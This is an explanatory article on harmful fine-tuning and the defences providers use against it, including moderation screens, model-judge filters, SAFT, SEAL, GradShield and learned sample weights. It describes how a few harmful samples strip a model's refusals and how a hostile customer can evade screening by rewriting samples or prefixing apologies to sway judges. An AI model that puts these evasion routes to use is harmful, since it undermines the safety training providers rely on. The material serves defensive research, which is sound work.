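# Removing or weighting training data to defend against harmful fine-tuning: hard selection, hand-set thresholds and adaptive weights

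## Harmful fine-tuning and the choice between removing and weighting samples

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it picks up a particular task, tone or format. Companies such as OpenAI and Mistral sell this as a service. A customer uploads a file of prompts and the answers the model should give, the company trains its model on the file, and the customer then queries the customised model on the company's servers. Before offering this service, the company gives the model safety training (or alignment), which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help building a bomb. Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that weakens this safety training because the customer's file contains harmful samples, typically dangerous questions with answers that comply.

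Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's commercial models, on ten harmful examples through the company's fine-tuning service. The service let them choose only the number of passes through the data. The job cost less than $0.20, and afterwards the model complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that training on ordinary, benign datasets weakened safety, though to a lesser extent.

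Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, which has entries up to February 2026, report that OpenAI and Google have since begun to screen uploads with moderation models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text. Screening makes the original attack less effective but does not remove the weakness behind it, and researchers continue to publish attacks that evade screening and defences that go beyond it.

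### Who controls what

Most of this research shares a threat model that Huang and colleagues set out explicitly. The customer decides what goes into the user dataset, including the fraction that is harmful, called the harmful share and written *p*. This share can be zero, and the provider normally does not know it. The provider controls the whole training process, including the algorithm and its settings, and may also filter or alter the data. *Antibody* (2026), a defence paper, uses the same threat model.

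A customer can upload harmful data by accident, for example by training a chatbot on conversations collected from social media without checking them for abuse and dangerous advice. Huang and colleagues consider this the more common case. They also describe a hostile customer who poisons the model on purpose, draws harmful answers out of it, and then holds the provider legally responsible because the answers came from its servers. The difference matters for any defence that inspects data, because only a hostile customer would rewrite harmful samples until they pass.

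Many defences assume that the provider has an alignment dataset, a set of harmful prompts each paired with a safe answer, usually a refusal. Such data is easy to get from public collections such as BeaverTails. The provider can use it to align the model initially, and later as a reference for safe behaviour while training on a customer's file. Some defences also assume a harmful dataset, which pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers and is used to simulate attacks in advance. Huang and colleagues insist that these samples must differ from the ones in the attack, because success against attack data that the defence has already used is not evidence that it works.

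### How a small harmful share undoes refusals

Researchers judge a defence by two numbers. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to test prompts that a moderation model classes as unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tuning accuracy is the model's accuracy on the customer's task, for instance the percentage of maths problems for which its final answer is correct. Both are needed because a provider could keep the harmful score near its starting point by discarding the customer's whole file, but the model would then not learn the task.

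Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, show what happens with no defence. They aligned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 samples. The benign samples came from SST2, a task of labelling sentences as positive or negative, and the harmful ones came from BeaverTails.

| Harmful share of the user dataset | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
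|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuning accuracy (%) | 81.5 | 91.7 | 93.1 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

Fifty harmful samples in a thousand were enough to make more than a fifth of the test answers unsafe. Task accuracy was lowest on the clean dataset, so a provider that checked only how well the customised model did its task would not notice the problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment had made the model less able to adapt, and that the harmful samples partly reversed this.

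*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) reports a less clear-cut result from fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had already aligned, on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails. The harmful score was 35.2 when 10% of the pairs were harmful and 40.9 when 30% were, while a measure of how closely the model's answers to benign questions matched the reference answers barely changed. Removing every sample labelled harmful from the 30% dataset lowered the score only to 32.0, so those samples accounted for about nine points of the 40.9. One likely reason is that the "benign" pairs came from the same collection as the harmful ones and were much more similar to them than film-review sentences are. A harmful score is therefore meaningful only relative to the baseline of its own experiment. Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable,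 because some use a moderation model while others, including Qi and colleagues, have GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5.

Changes in the loss, the quantity that training reduces, partly explain why so few harmful samples have such a large effect. The loss is high when the model gives the target answer a low probability. In experiments reported in a survey by Huang and colleagues, training on harmful samples lowered the loss both on those samples and on harmful samples the model had never seen, so the model had become more willing to comply in general. The loss on the alignment dataset rose as the harmful share grew, which means the model became less likely to give the refusals it had learned earlier. The survey also finds that the model's internal representations of the alignment prompts drift further as the harmful share grows, and suggests this drift as a plausible cause.

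### Defences before, during and after fine-tuning

A provider can intervene at three stages. (Huang and colleagues add a fourth, much earlier one, which is to clean the text on which the model first learns language.)

*Before fine-tuning*, the provider tries to make the aligned model harder to corrupt. Vaccine, an early method, trains the model to keep its refusals even under the most damaging small disturbance to its internal representations. Booster simulates a step of harmful training and teaches the model to learn less from it. The provider does this once for all customers, but must do it before seeing any of their data.

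*After fine-tuning*, the provider repairs the damage. Antidote, for example, looks for the parameters responsible for harmful behaviour and sets them to zero. According to the survey, repeating the full safety training is unattractive because it is expensive for every request and can undo part of the customer's fine-tuning.

*During fine-tuning*, the provider has the customer's file and can adapt to it. Some methods limit how far the model moves from its aligned state, some change the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), and some mix in alignment data. *SPARD* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updates that improve performance on the task and corrections that pull the model back towards safe behaviour. It also selects data, but from the provider's safe examples.

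Removing or weighting the customer's samples also belongs to this middle stage, in that it changes what the model learns from a particular file. Some of these methods choose the data before training starts, and others adjust the weights throughout training.

### Removing and weighting as one objective

Removal and weighting look like different operations, but both fit one formula. Write θ for the model's parameters, $z_i$ for the *i*-th of *N* samples in the user dataset, and ℓ for the loss. Give each sample a weight $w_i$. Training then looks for the parameters that solve

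$$\min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

With every weight equal to 1 this is ordinary fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues write as a plain sum of losses. *Hard selection* restricts each weight to 0 or 1, so that a sample is either out or fully in. *Soft weighting* allows any value in between. A training step with step size η changes the parameters like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, \nabla \ell(\theta; z_i).$$

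The gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta; z_i)$ gives the direction in which sample *i* changes the model, and the weight scales how far. (In practice each step uses a small batch of samples, which does not affect the point.)

Suppose a scoring method has estimated how harmful each of five invented samples is, from 0 to 1. Hard selection removes every sample with an estimate above 0.5, and soft weighting gives each sample a weight of one minus its estimate.

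| Sample | Estimate | Weight, no defence | Weight, hard selection | Weight, soft weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film review with the label "positive" | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2. Film review with the label "negative" | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3. Film review with the label "positive" | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4. Review of a thriller about a poisoner, with the label "negative" | 0.55 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
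| 5. Question about poisoning a neighbour, with working instructions | 0.90 | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose each review moves the model one unit towards the customer's task, and sample 5 moves it one unit towards complying with dangerous requests. Without a defence, the step contains four units of the task and one of harm. Hard selection removes all the harm but also loses the thriller review, which leaves three units of the task. Soft weighting gives 3.2 units of the task and 0.1 of harm.

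If the scoring method had wrongly given sample 5 an estimate of 0.45, hard selection would have let in the full unit of harm and soft weighting would have let in 0.55. Soft weighting therefore reduces the effect of both false positives (benign samples wrongly removed) and false negatives (harmful samples wrongly kept). Its drawback is that every sample with a weight above zero still influences training. Even a small influence can add up, because training usually goes through the data several times. Over twenty passes, a weight of 0.1 amounts to roughly two full passes over the poisoning instructions.

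Continuous weights can be fixed or learned. The soft weights in the table came from a fixed score. In the methods that matter most here, an algorithm learns the weights from the data and the alignment dataset, and a harmful sample's weight can keep falling during training. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses learned weights for hard selection. It learns continuous weights, uses them only to rank the samples, then keeps the top-ranked samples and drops the rest.

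Hard selection by score needs a cut-off, which can be either a *value threshold* or a *ratio threshold*. A value threshold is a fixed score τ. A sample with score $s_i$ gets weight $w_i = 0$ if $s_i > \tau$ and $w_i = 1$ otherwise, as in the SAFT method of Choi and colleagues. With a ratio threshold, the provider sorts the samples by score and keeps or removes a set percentage, as SEAL does.

On the five samples above, a value threshold of 0.5 removes samples 4 and 5, while a ratio threshold that removes the worst 20% takes out only sample 5, which happens to be right. But a good ratio depends on the share of harmful samples in the file, and a good value depends on how the scores are distributed. If the next file contains five plain film reviews, the value threshold removes nothing, but the ratio threshold still discards one. If three of the five samples are harmful, the ratio threshold leaves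 two of them in. The value threshold removes all three, provided they also score above 0.5, but scores may not keep the same meaning from one dataset to the next.

### The claim in dispute

In an October 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues propose the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which learns a continuous weight for every sample during training instead of applying a cut-off. They write that previous approaches typically relied on hard selection, using either "less effective heuristic rules" or "manually tuned thresholds". They cite SAFT and SEAL for the thresholds. For the heuristic rules, they cite a survey of language models as judges and a paper on how artifacts in a text can mislead such judges when they evaluate safety. The "rules" are therefore mostly model judges, meaning language models that the provider asks whether a sample is harmful.

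That sentence argues for a rival method and combines several claims that could be right or wrong independently. The two approaches differ in how a provider can set a threshold without knowing what share of the data is harmful, and in the effect of a misclassified sample. Both also depend on whether any method can recognise dangerous samples, since benign-looking data can weaken safety too. Hu and colleagues report comparisons that favour their own method by a wide margin, but how much these and other published comparisons show is also in dispute.

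## The case for screening data with rules and model judges

The simplest defence is to inspect the customer's file before training and remove or send back whatever looks harmful. A provider can do this with a fixed rule (such as a limit on how violent a text may be), a moderation model or a model judge.

The case for screening is largely practical. It leaves the training procedure unchanged, so a provider can add it to an existing service and use the same filter for every model it offers. Screening takes one pass through the file, whereas training may take twenty. It also requires few other resources. By comparison, SAFT needs access to the model's internal representations, and the Bayesian Data Scheduler needs an alignment dataset and has to recompute each sample's loss throughout training.

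Screening also produces a list of flagged samples, which an engineer can read and a customer can dispute. A learned weight of 0.3 is harder to dispute because it results from many small updates and comes with no explanation. A bare "yes, harmful" doesn't include a reason either, but a category such as "violence" does. The list is most useful to a customer who uploaded harmful data by accident and wants to know which lines to fix.

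### What providers check

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a screen of this kind for the OpenAI models that customers can fine-tune on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. As of November 2025, the service checked training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it found content above a severity level set by Microsoft, the whole job failed, and the customer was not charged. The customer then received a message naming the categories and asking for corrected data. Customers could not change the severity levels.

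Microsoft returns the file for the customer to edit, whereas hard selection, as defined earlier, would give the flagged samples a weight of 0 and train on the rest. Honest customers may well prefer editing the file themselves to having samples silently deleted, but a hostile customer could use the feedback to rewrite harmful samples and resubmit them until they pass.

One customer's experience shows why the record is useful and how a false positive can block a legitimate job. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) described a job that failed the "responsible AI" checks for violence, apparently on 70 samples. The error message gave line numbers, but Ayala's organisation needed those samples to train a classifier. Its existing permission to modify the content filters on deployed models did not help, because the training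 check was separate. A classifier has to train on violent text to recognise it, but a check on content alone detects the violence without considering what the model would learn from the sample.

Microsoft checks the trained model as well as the data. Its service simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, described a similar test in June 2026. The test covers 13 categories, including instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a preset pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks a model that fails too many examples in any one of them. The customer can see which categories failed.

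Testing the finished model catches harm that the data check missed, without identifying the samples responsible. But if the model fails, the customer gets no usable model and the provider has already paid for the training. Results can also change for the same dataset. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model now produced a failing one, with the same random seed and settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

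OpenAI is meanwhile phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to the platform on May 7, 2026, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft announced that it would be the only provider of fine-tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April 2026, so its screen is now the one that applies to training data for those two models.

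### Turning a question into a filter

A model judge becomes a hard filter once it has only two permitted answers. Choi and colleagues tested this as a baseline for SAFT, under the name "Prompting". For each dialogue they asked a language model: "Is the following data sample harmful to use for fine-tuning?" The model had to reply with yes or no, and they removed every dialogue that drew a yes. In terms of sample weights:

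$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge answers "Yes" to sample } i, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The provider sets no threshold here, which looks like an advantage over methods that score samples. But there is still a threshold inside the model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and if it always gives the likelier one, it says yes whenever "yes" is more probable than "no". The provider does not see how close the decision was and can move the cut only indirectly, by rewording the question. (A provider that can read the probabilities could use them as a score, but it would then have a threshold to set like everyone else.)

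Choi and colleagues tested the filter on the BeaverTails mixtures described earlier, again with the 7B chat version of Llama 2. They also tried removing as many samples at random as SAFT had removed. The harmful scores below are averages over three runs.

| Harmful share of the user dataset | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 35.2 | 37.3 | 39.4 | 39.9 | 40.9 |
| Model judge | 35.2 | 34.9 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 40.5 |
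| Random removal | 32.8 | 35.1 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 37.5 |

The judge made almost no difference when 10% or 30% of the data was harmful. At 15% and 20% it lowered the score by 2.4 and 1.5 points, both more than the variation between runs, and at 25% the score was slightly higher than with no filter. Removing exactly the harmful examples, using their labels, had lowered the score at 30% by about nine points, while the judge lowered it by 0.4.

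Random removal did better than the judge at four of the five shares, but the comparison is uneven because random removal took out as many samples as SAFT did, not as many as the judge did. Any removal shortens training and takes out some harmful pairs along with benign ones, so a filter can lower the harmful score a little even if it selects samples no better than chance.

Choi and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen harmful sample above a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing scores 0.5. For a judge that gives only yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of harmful samples it flags and the share of benign samples it lets through. A judge that flagged 20% of the harmful samples and 25% of the benign ones would score (0.20 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.475. The judge in the experiment did worse than random filtering, which suggests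 that it flagged benign samples at a higher rate than harmful ones.

The wording of the judge's prompt may be part of the reason. BeaverTails contains many dialogues in which a dangerous question gets a safe answer, and these count as benign. A judge that classifies dialogues by topic will flag them along with the harmful ones, and the phrase "harmful to use for fine-tuning" does little to clarify the difference.

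The experiment went even worse with Vicuna 7B, another open chat model. The judge removed most of the dataset, and Choi and colleagues reported no results because training on the remainder would have been meaningless. They do not name the judge, but each model probably judged its own training data, since the same question had such different effects in the two experiments.

They also fine-tuned on 3,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations published by Anthropic, with an unknown share of harmful examples. The harmful score was 18.7 with no filter, 17.6 with the judge and 16.3 with random removal. The judge slightly reduced the similarity between the model's answers to benign questions and the reference answers, from 0.462 to 0.451, while random removal raised it to 0.473.

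### How an apology can sway a judge

The two works that Hu and colleagues cite against heuristic rules are general studies of model judges. Neither tests a defence against harmful fine-tuning, and even the one on safety judgements is only indirectly relevant to screening.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges from five model families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Safety annotators wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, child sexual abuse material, toxicity, sexually explicit content and self-harm. The researchers collected answers from a range of models and arranged them into 2,303 pairs. Each judge had to pick the safer answer in a pair or declare a tie.

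They then altered the answers in ways that should not affect safety. They put an apology at the start, cited a fake authority, added a friendly offer of further help, reworded the answer to make it longer, or swapped the order of the pair. In one example, the altered answer apologises that a chatbot cannot respond to the request, then supplies the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

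In the first test, each answer competed with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The measure was the altered copy's wins minus the original's, as a percentage of all comparisons. With an added apology it came to 97 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for GPT-4o and 66 for Llama 3 70B. Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2, while the smaller Command R counted the apology against an answer, at −49. (Cohere, where both researchers work, makes the two Command R models.)

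The second test was more realistic. It paired answers from two different models, and the researchers altered all the answers from one of them. An apology now changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the answers mattered more, with a shift of up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

A filter checks one sample at a time, so the order effect does not carry over. The apology effect might, because a hostile customer can easily put an apology in front of every harmful answer. The 97 for GPT-4 Turbo comes from comparing otherwise identical answers, where even a faint preference decides every comparison, so it does not mean that 97% of such samples would pass a filter. This is probably also why the shifts were so much smaller when the answers differed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not ask for verdicts on single samples, so we can't infer from their results how often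 an apology would make a filter accept a harmful sample it would otherwise reject.

Their findings on validation apply more directly to filters. The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 62% to 71% of cases, and larger models agreed more often than smaller ones. But the judges that agreed more often were not reliably less affected by superficial features. If most of the safe answers in a labelled test set begin with an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will score well on it. Safe answers to dangerous questions are often refusals, so a provider that tests its filter on such data could see high accuracy even if the filter only detects the wording of refusals.

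Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were also inconsistent as judges, changing between 3.1% and 5.7% of their verdicts when they repeated the same task at the setting meant to remove randomness. If that rate held for yes-or-no screening, two runs over a file of 3,000 samples would disagree on roughly 90 to 170 of them. The record would still show which samples the filter had removed, but another run could remove different ones.

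Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a jury of three models, chosen partly for their opposing biases. Its majority vote was much less sensitive to the alterations than single judges were, though apologies and order still affected it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a text contains misinformation. Microsoft's check by category is closer to this than the single broad question in the SAFT paper.

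### What a better judge could change

Defenders of screening can fairly reply to the SAFT result that a provider could improve on every part of the judge's setup. The judge was in all likelihood a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, and it was asked one vague question, with no definition of harm and no chance to reason before answering. The judges in *Safer or Luckier?* were mostly much stronger, but they also date from 2023 and 2024, and they compared pairs of answers instead of filtering a dataset. Neither study provides much evidence about how well a 2026 model with a careful prompt would screen training data.

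Dedicated moderation models can also screen training data, and research on harmful fine-tuning already uses them for evaluation. Choi and colleagues, for instance, compute their harmful scores with a moderation model released alongside BeaverTails. Anyone who trusts it to assess a fine-tuned model's answers has some reason to trust it on similar training data. However, it should not both screen the data and score the answers in the same experiment. Harmful samples it missed would stay in the training data, and it would probably miss the same kind of harm in the answers.

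The benefit of a better judge also depends on the dataset. In the film-review experiment by Hu and colleagues, a filter that caught every harmful sample would solve nearly the whole problem, and film reviews are easy to tell from questions about weapons. In the BeaverTails experiment, removing every sample labelled harmful still left most of the harmful score in place, so a stronger judge that followed the same labels could do no better. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) likewise describes training samples that were not explicitly harmful and that content moderation did not flag.

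## The case for scoring samples and cutting at a threshold

A model judge assesses a sample by its text. SAFT and SEAL, which the Bayesian Data Scheduler paper cites for "manually tuned thresholds", instead score each sample by measuring something in the model, then either keep or remove it. SAFT's score is based on where the sample lies among the model's internal representations of the whole file. SEAL's is based on how badly the sample fits a model that also has to do well on safe data.

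### SAFT: scoring samples by how far they stand out

Choi and colleagues start from a file in which nobody has labelled any sample as harmful or benign. They treat it as a mixture of two distributions, with λ as their symbol for the harmful share:

$$P = \lambda \, P_{\text{harmful}} + (1-\lambda) \, P_{\text{benign}}.$$

A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts that the model treats alike have embeddings that lie close together. Choi and colleagues expected these embeddings to hold more information about whether a text is harmful than the model's yes-or-no answer when asked directly.

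The provider first runs every sample through the model and records the embedding $z_i$ at the point where the answer begins. (Choi and colleagues found that this separated harmful from benign samples better than the end of the answer did.) It then subtracts the average embedding of the file, μ, so that the cloud of points has its centre at zero:

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i - \mu.$$

Next, it stacks the *N* centred embeddings into a matrix **Z**, one per row, and computes the singular value decomposition

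$$\mathbf{Z} = \mathbf{U} \mathbf{\Sigma} \mathbf{V}^{\top}.$$

The columns of **V** are directions at right angles to one another, in order of how much of the cloud's spread lies along them. The first column, $v_1$, is the direction in which the points are most spread out:

$$v_1 = \underset{\|v\|=1}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \langle z_i, v \rangle^2.$$

Here $\langle z_i, v \rangle$ is the projection of sample *i* on *v*, meaning how far from the centre the sample lies along that direction. SAFT compares the square of this distance along $v_1$ with its value threshold τ:

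$$s_i = \langle z_i, v_1 \rangle^2.$$

A more general version averages over the top *k* directions:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle z_i, v_j \rangle^2.$$

Using more directions made detection worse. With Llama 2 and 30% harmful data, AUROC fell from 0.69 with one direction to 0.59 with 32. Embeddings from the middle of the network, around layer 15, worked best. An AUROC of 0.69 is well above chance, but it still means a benign sample outscores a harmful one almost a third of the time.

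### Why harmful samples should lie far out

Choi and colleagues argue that harmful samples are anomalies, so they lie further from the centre than benign ones do and pull $v_1$ towards themselves. A simplified case shows when this should hold. Put all the benign samples at one point and all the harmful ones at another, a distance *D* away. The average lies nearer to the larger group. If the harmful share is *p*, the benign samples are *pD* from the centre and the harmful ones (1 − *p*)*D*, and their scores are

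$$s_{\text{benign}} = p^2 D^2, \qquad s_{\text{harmful}} = (1-p)^2 D^2.$$

When 20% of the samples are harmful, they score sixteen times as high as the benign ones. At 30% they score about five times as high, and at 50% the two scores are equal. Above 50% the order reverses, and SAFT would remove the benign samples. Choi and colleagues tested harmful shares of 10% to 30%, reasoning that most samples in a real file are benign.

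The argument also holds only if the samples differ mainly in harmfulness, because $v_1$ follows the largest spread, whatever its cause. In a file that is half English and half French, it might separate the two languages instead. This kind of mismatch is more likely when the harmful share is very small. In the simplified case, the distance between the groups contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*D*² to the spread, which is 0.16*D*² at a share of 20% but only 0.01*D*² at 1%. A handful of harmful samples would lie far from the centre, but along a direction that the decomposition might not rank first.

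As a worked example, suppose the model's embeddings of the five samples from the earlier table had only two numbers each, with the invented values below. Their average is (3, 3), and after centring, they spread most along the direction $v_1$ = (0.8, 0.6).

| Sample | Embedding | Centred | Projection on $v_1$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Film review, "positive" | (0.8, 2.6) | (−2.2, −0.4) | −2 | 4 |
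| 2. Film review, "negative" | (3.4, 0.8) | (0.4, −2.2) | −1 | 1 |
| 3. Film review, "positive" | (2.2, 2.4) | (−0.8, −0.6) | −1 | 1 |
| 4. Thriller review, "negative" | (2.4, 3.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Poisoning question with instructions | (6.2, 5.4) | (3.2, 2.4) | 4 | 16 |

For sample 5 the projection is 3.2 × 0.8 + 2.4 × 0.6 = 4, and its square is 16. The squared projections add up to 22, compared with 6 for the perpendicular direction, so $v_1$ captures most of the spread. Any threshold from 4 up to just below 16 removes the poisoning question and keeps the rest.

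The thriller review gets the lowest score, even though it lies closer to the poisoning question along $v_1$ than any other review. Squaring discards the sign, so a sample between the two groups can land near the centre and score lower than a plain review on the far side. The score can pick out a distant group, but it does not grade samples by how harmful they are, so a mildly harmful sample may well score lower than a harmless one.

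### What SAFT achieved

In the BeaverTails experiments with Llama 2 and 25% harmful data, SAFT lowered the harmful score from 39.9 without a filter to 28.8, a relative reduction of 27.8%. Removing the same number of samples at random lowered it only to 37.9, so most of SAFT's reduction came from which samples it removed rather than from the smaller dataset. The similarity between the model's answers to benign questions and the reference answers stayed almost the same, at 0.512 against 0.506.

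SAFT's harmful score was also nearly constant across the five mixtures, between 27.6 and 29.6, while the score without a filter rose with the harmful share. With a 30% harmful share, SAFT's score was slightly below the 32.0 that came from removing exactly the samples labelled harmful. Choi and colleagues broke down the results for that mixture by BeaverTails' 14 categories of harm and found a reduction in every one. The reduction was largest, at almost half, for controversial political topics and for terrorism and organised crime, and smallest for privacy violations.

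The result on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations is weaker. SAFT lowered the harmful score from 18.7 to 14.8, but random removal lowered it to 16.3, which is about 60% of the same reduction. This was a harder test, because the labelled samples used to set the threshold still came from BeaverTails.

### Scoring the effect of a sample on safety

A sample's position among the embeddings is only indirectly related to what the model would learn from it. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also scores samples and cuts at a threshold, but its score directly estimates each sample's effect on safety. Ideally, a provider would measure this effect by training the model with and without the sample and comparing how safe the two models are. That would take a separate training run for every sample, so *GradShield* uses gradients to approximate the difference.

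Their safety measure, *S*, is how strongly the model prefers to begin its reply to a dangerous prompt with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", over "Sure". One training step on sample *i* changes it by roughly

$$S\big(\theta - \eta \nabla \ell(\theta; z_i)\big) - S(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla \ell(\theta; z_i) \cdot \nabla S(\theta).$$

If the product of the two gradients is positive, the step makes the model less safe. GradShield's score is essentially this product, which the provider computes on the aligned model before any fine-tuning. The full version also accounts for how the training algorithm rescales gradients. A single dangerous prompt was enough to compute *S*, and scoring the whole file takes about as much compute as one pass of fine-tuning.

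GradShield kept the rate at which models complied with harmful prompts below 6% in its tests, using a threshold that it adjusts to each file. The service first fine-tunes on all the data and filters it only if the resulting model fails a safety test, so the method depends on a reliable test. The score can in principle catch a sample that looks harmless but makes refusals less likely, which a judge that sees only the text would miss.

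Both scores are computed from the model as it was before fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues object to one-off scores of this general kind, such as those that compare a sample's gradient with the gradient on safe data, because they are not designed to minimize the safety loss after training on the selected data. SEAL is meant to minimize that loss by choosing weights according to the model that training with them would produce.

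### Bilevel optimisation

Choosing weights in this way is called bilevel optimisation because it puts one optimisation problem inside another. The lower level trains the model on the customer's data with a given set of weights. The upper level adjusts the weights so that the trained model does well on safe data.

An invented model with a single parameter θ shows how the levels interact. The user dataset has one benign sample with loss (θ − 1)² and one harmful sample with loss (θ − 5)². Training on the benign sample alone would give θ = 1, and training on the harmful one alone would give θ = 5. The loss on the safe data is θ², which is lowest at 0. If the benign sample has weight *w* and the harmful one 1 − *w*, the lower level ends at the weighted average:

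$$\theta^*(w) = w \cdot 1 + (1-w) \cdot 5 = 5 - 4w.$$

With equal weights, θ is 3 and the safe loss is 9. Raising *w* to 0.75 gives θ = 2 and a safe loss of 4, and at *w* = 1 the safe loss is 1. The upper level therefore moves all the weight to the benign sample, although nobody has labelled either sample. It cannot reach a safe loss of 0 because it can change only the weights, and no mixture of these two samples would train the model to θ = 0.

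SEAL applies the same idea to a language model. It has a set of safe samples and *N* samples from the customer, and stores one adjustable number $\omega_i$ for each customer sample. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\sigma_i(\omega) = \frac{\exp(\omega_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\omega_j)}.$$

The weights are therefore relative, and raising one lowers all the others. Write $L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$ for the model's average loss on the safe samples and $L_{\text{user}}(\theta, \omega)$ for its weighted loss on the customer's data:

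$$L_{\text{user}}(\theta, \omega) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sigma_j(\omega) \, \ell(\theta; z_j).$$

The full objective is then

$$\min_{\omega} \; L_{\text{safe}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{user}}(\theta, \omega).$$

Unlike the one-parameter model, a language model has no simple formula for θ*, so solving the problem directly would mean fine-tuning the model again after every change to the sample weights. Older algorithms avoid the repeated fine-tuning by using second derivatives, which take too much memory for models of this size.

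### How SEAL learns a ranking

Shen and colleagues instead use a penalty method. They no longer require the lower level to be fully solved, and add a cost for falling short of the solution. The shortfall is

$$g(\omega, \theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta, \omega) - \min_{\theta'} L_{\text{user}}(\theta', \omega),$$

which is zero when θ fits the weighted customer data as well as possible and positive otherwise. A single problem then replaces the two nested ones:

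$$\min_{\omega, \theta} \; (1-\gamma) \, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \gamma \, g(\omega, \theta).$$

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. A higher value brings θ closer to what fine-tuning on the weighted data would produce. SEAL starts with a low value, so the model first learns the safe data, and raises it as training goes on.

The algorithm keeps two copies of the model's trainable parameters. In every step it draws one safe sample and one customer sample, $z_j$. It updates the main copy, θ, on both samples and the auxiliary copy, $\hat{\theta}$, on the customer sample only:

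$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \big( (1-\gamma) \nabla \ell(\theta; z^{\text{safe}}) + \gamma \, \sigma_j(\omega) \nabla \ell(\theta; z_j) \big),$$

$$\hat{\theta} \leftarrow \hat{\theta} - \beta \, \sigma_j(\omega) \nabla \ell(\hat{\theta}; z_j).$$

It then compares how well the two copies fit the customer sample and changes the weights accordingly:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha \big( \ell(\theta; z_j) - \ell(\hat{\theta}; z_j) \big) \nabla \sigma_j(\omega).$$

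In these updates, α and β are step sizes. If the main copy, which has also learned the safe data, fits $z_j$ worse than the auxiliary copy does, the sample probably conflicts with the safe data, and its weight falls. In the one-parameter example with equal weights, the auxiliary copy settles at $\hat{\theta}$ = 3. Suppose the safe data pulls the main copy to θ = 2. The loss on the harmful sample is then 9 for the main copy and 4 for the auxiliary copy, a gap of 5, so the sample's weight falls. On the benign sample, the losses are 1 and 4, and the gap of −3 raises its weight.

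A second copy of a large model is expensive, so there is also a memory-saving version without one. It assumes that a model with far more parameters than there are samples could fit every customer sample almost perfectly. The lowest achievable loss is then close to zero whatever the weights are, and the update needs only the main copy's loss:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha \, \ell(\theta; z_j) \nabla \sigma_j(\omega).$$

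Whenever the algorithm draws a sample, it now lowers that sample's weight, and it does so most strongly for samples with a high loss. In the example, the downward push is 9 for the harmful sample and 1 for the benign one. This ranks the two correctly, but without the auxiliary copy the algorithm cannot distinguish a sample that conflicts with the safe data from one that is merely difficult or unusual.

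Shen and colleagues used the memory-saving version in their experiments, and examples of its rankings are consistent with this weakness. One of the lowest-ranked samples for Llama 3 was a question about training a dog to attack people, with an encouraging answer. Another was a harmless reading exercise whose answer began "No, sweetie", and a third stated only that the European University Association has its headquarters in Brussels. Shen and colleagues describe the bottom of the ranking as harmful or low-quality, but the sentence about Brussels seems to be neither.

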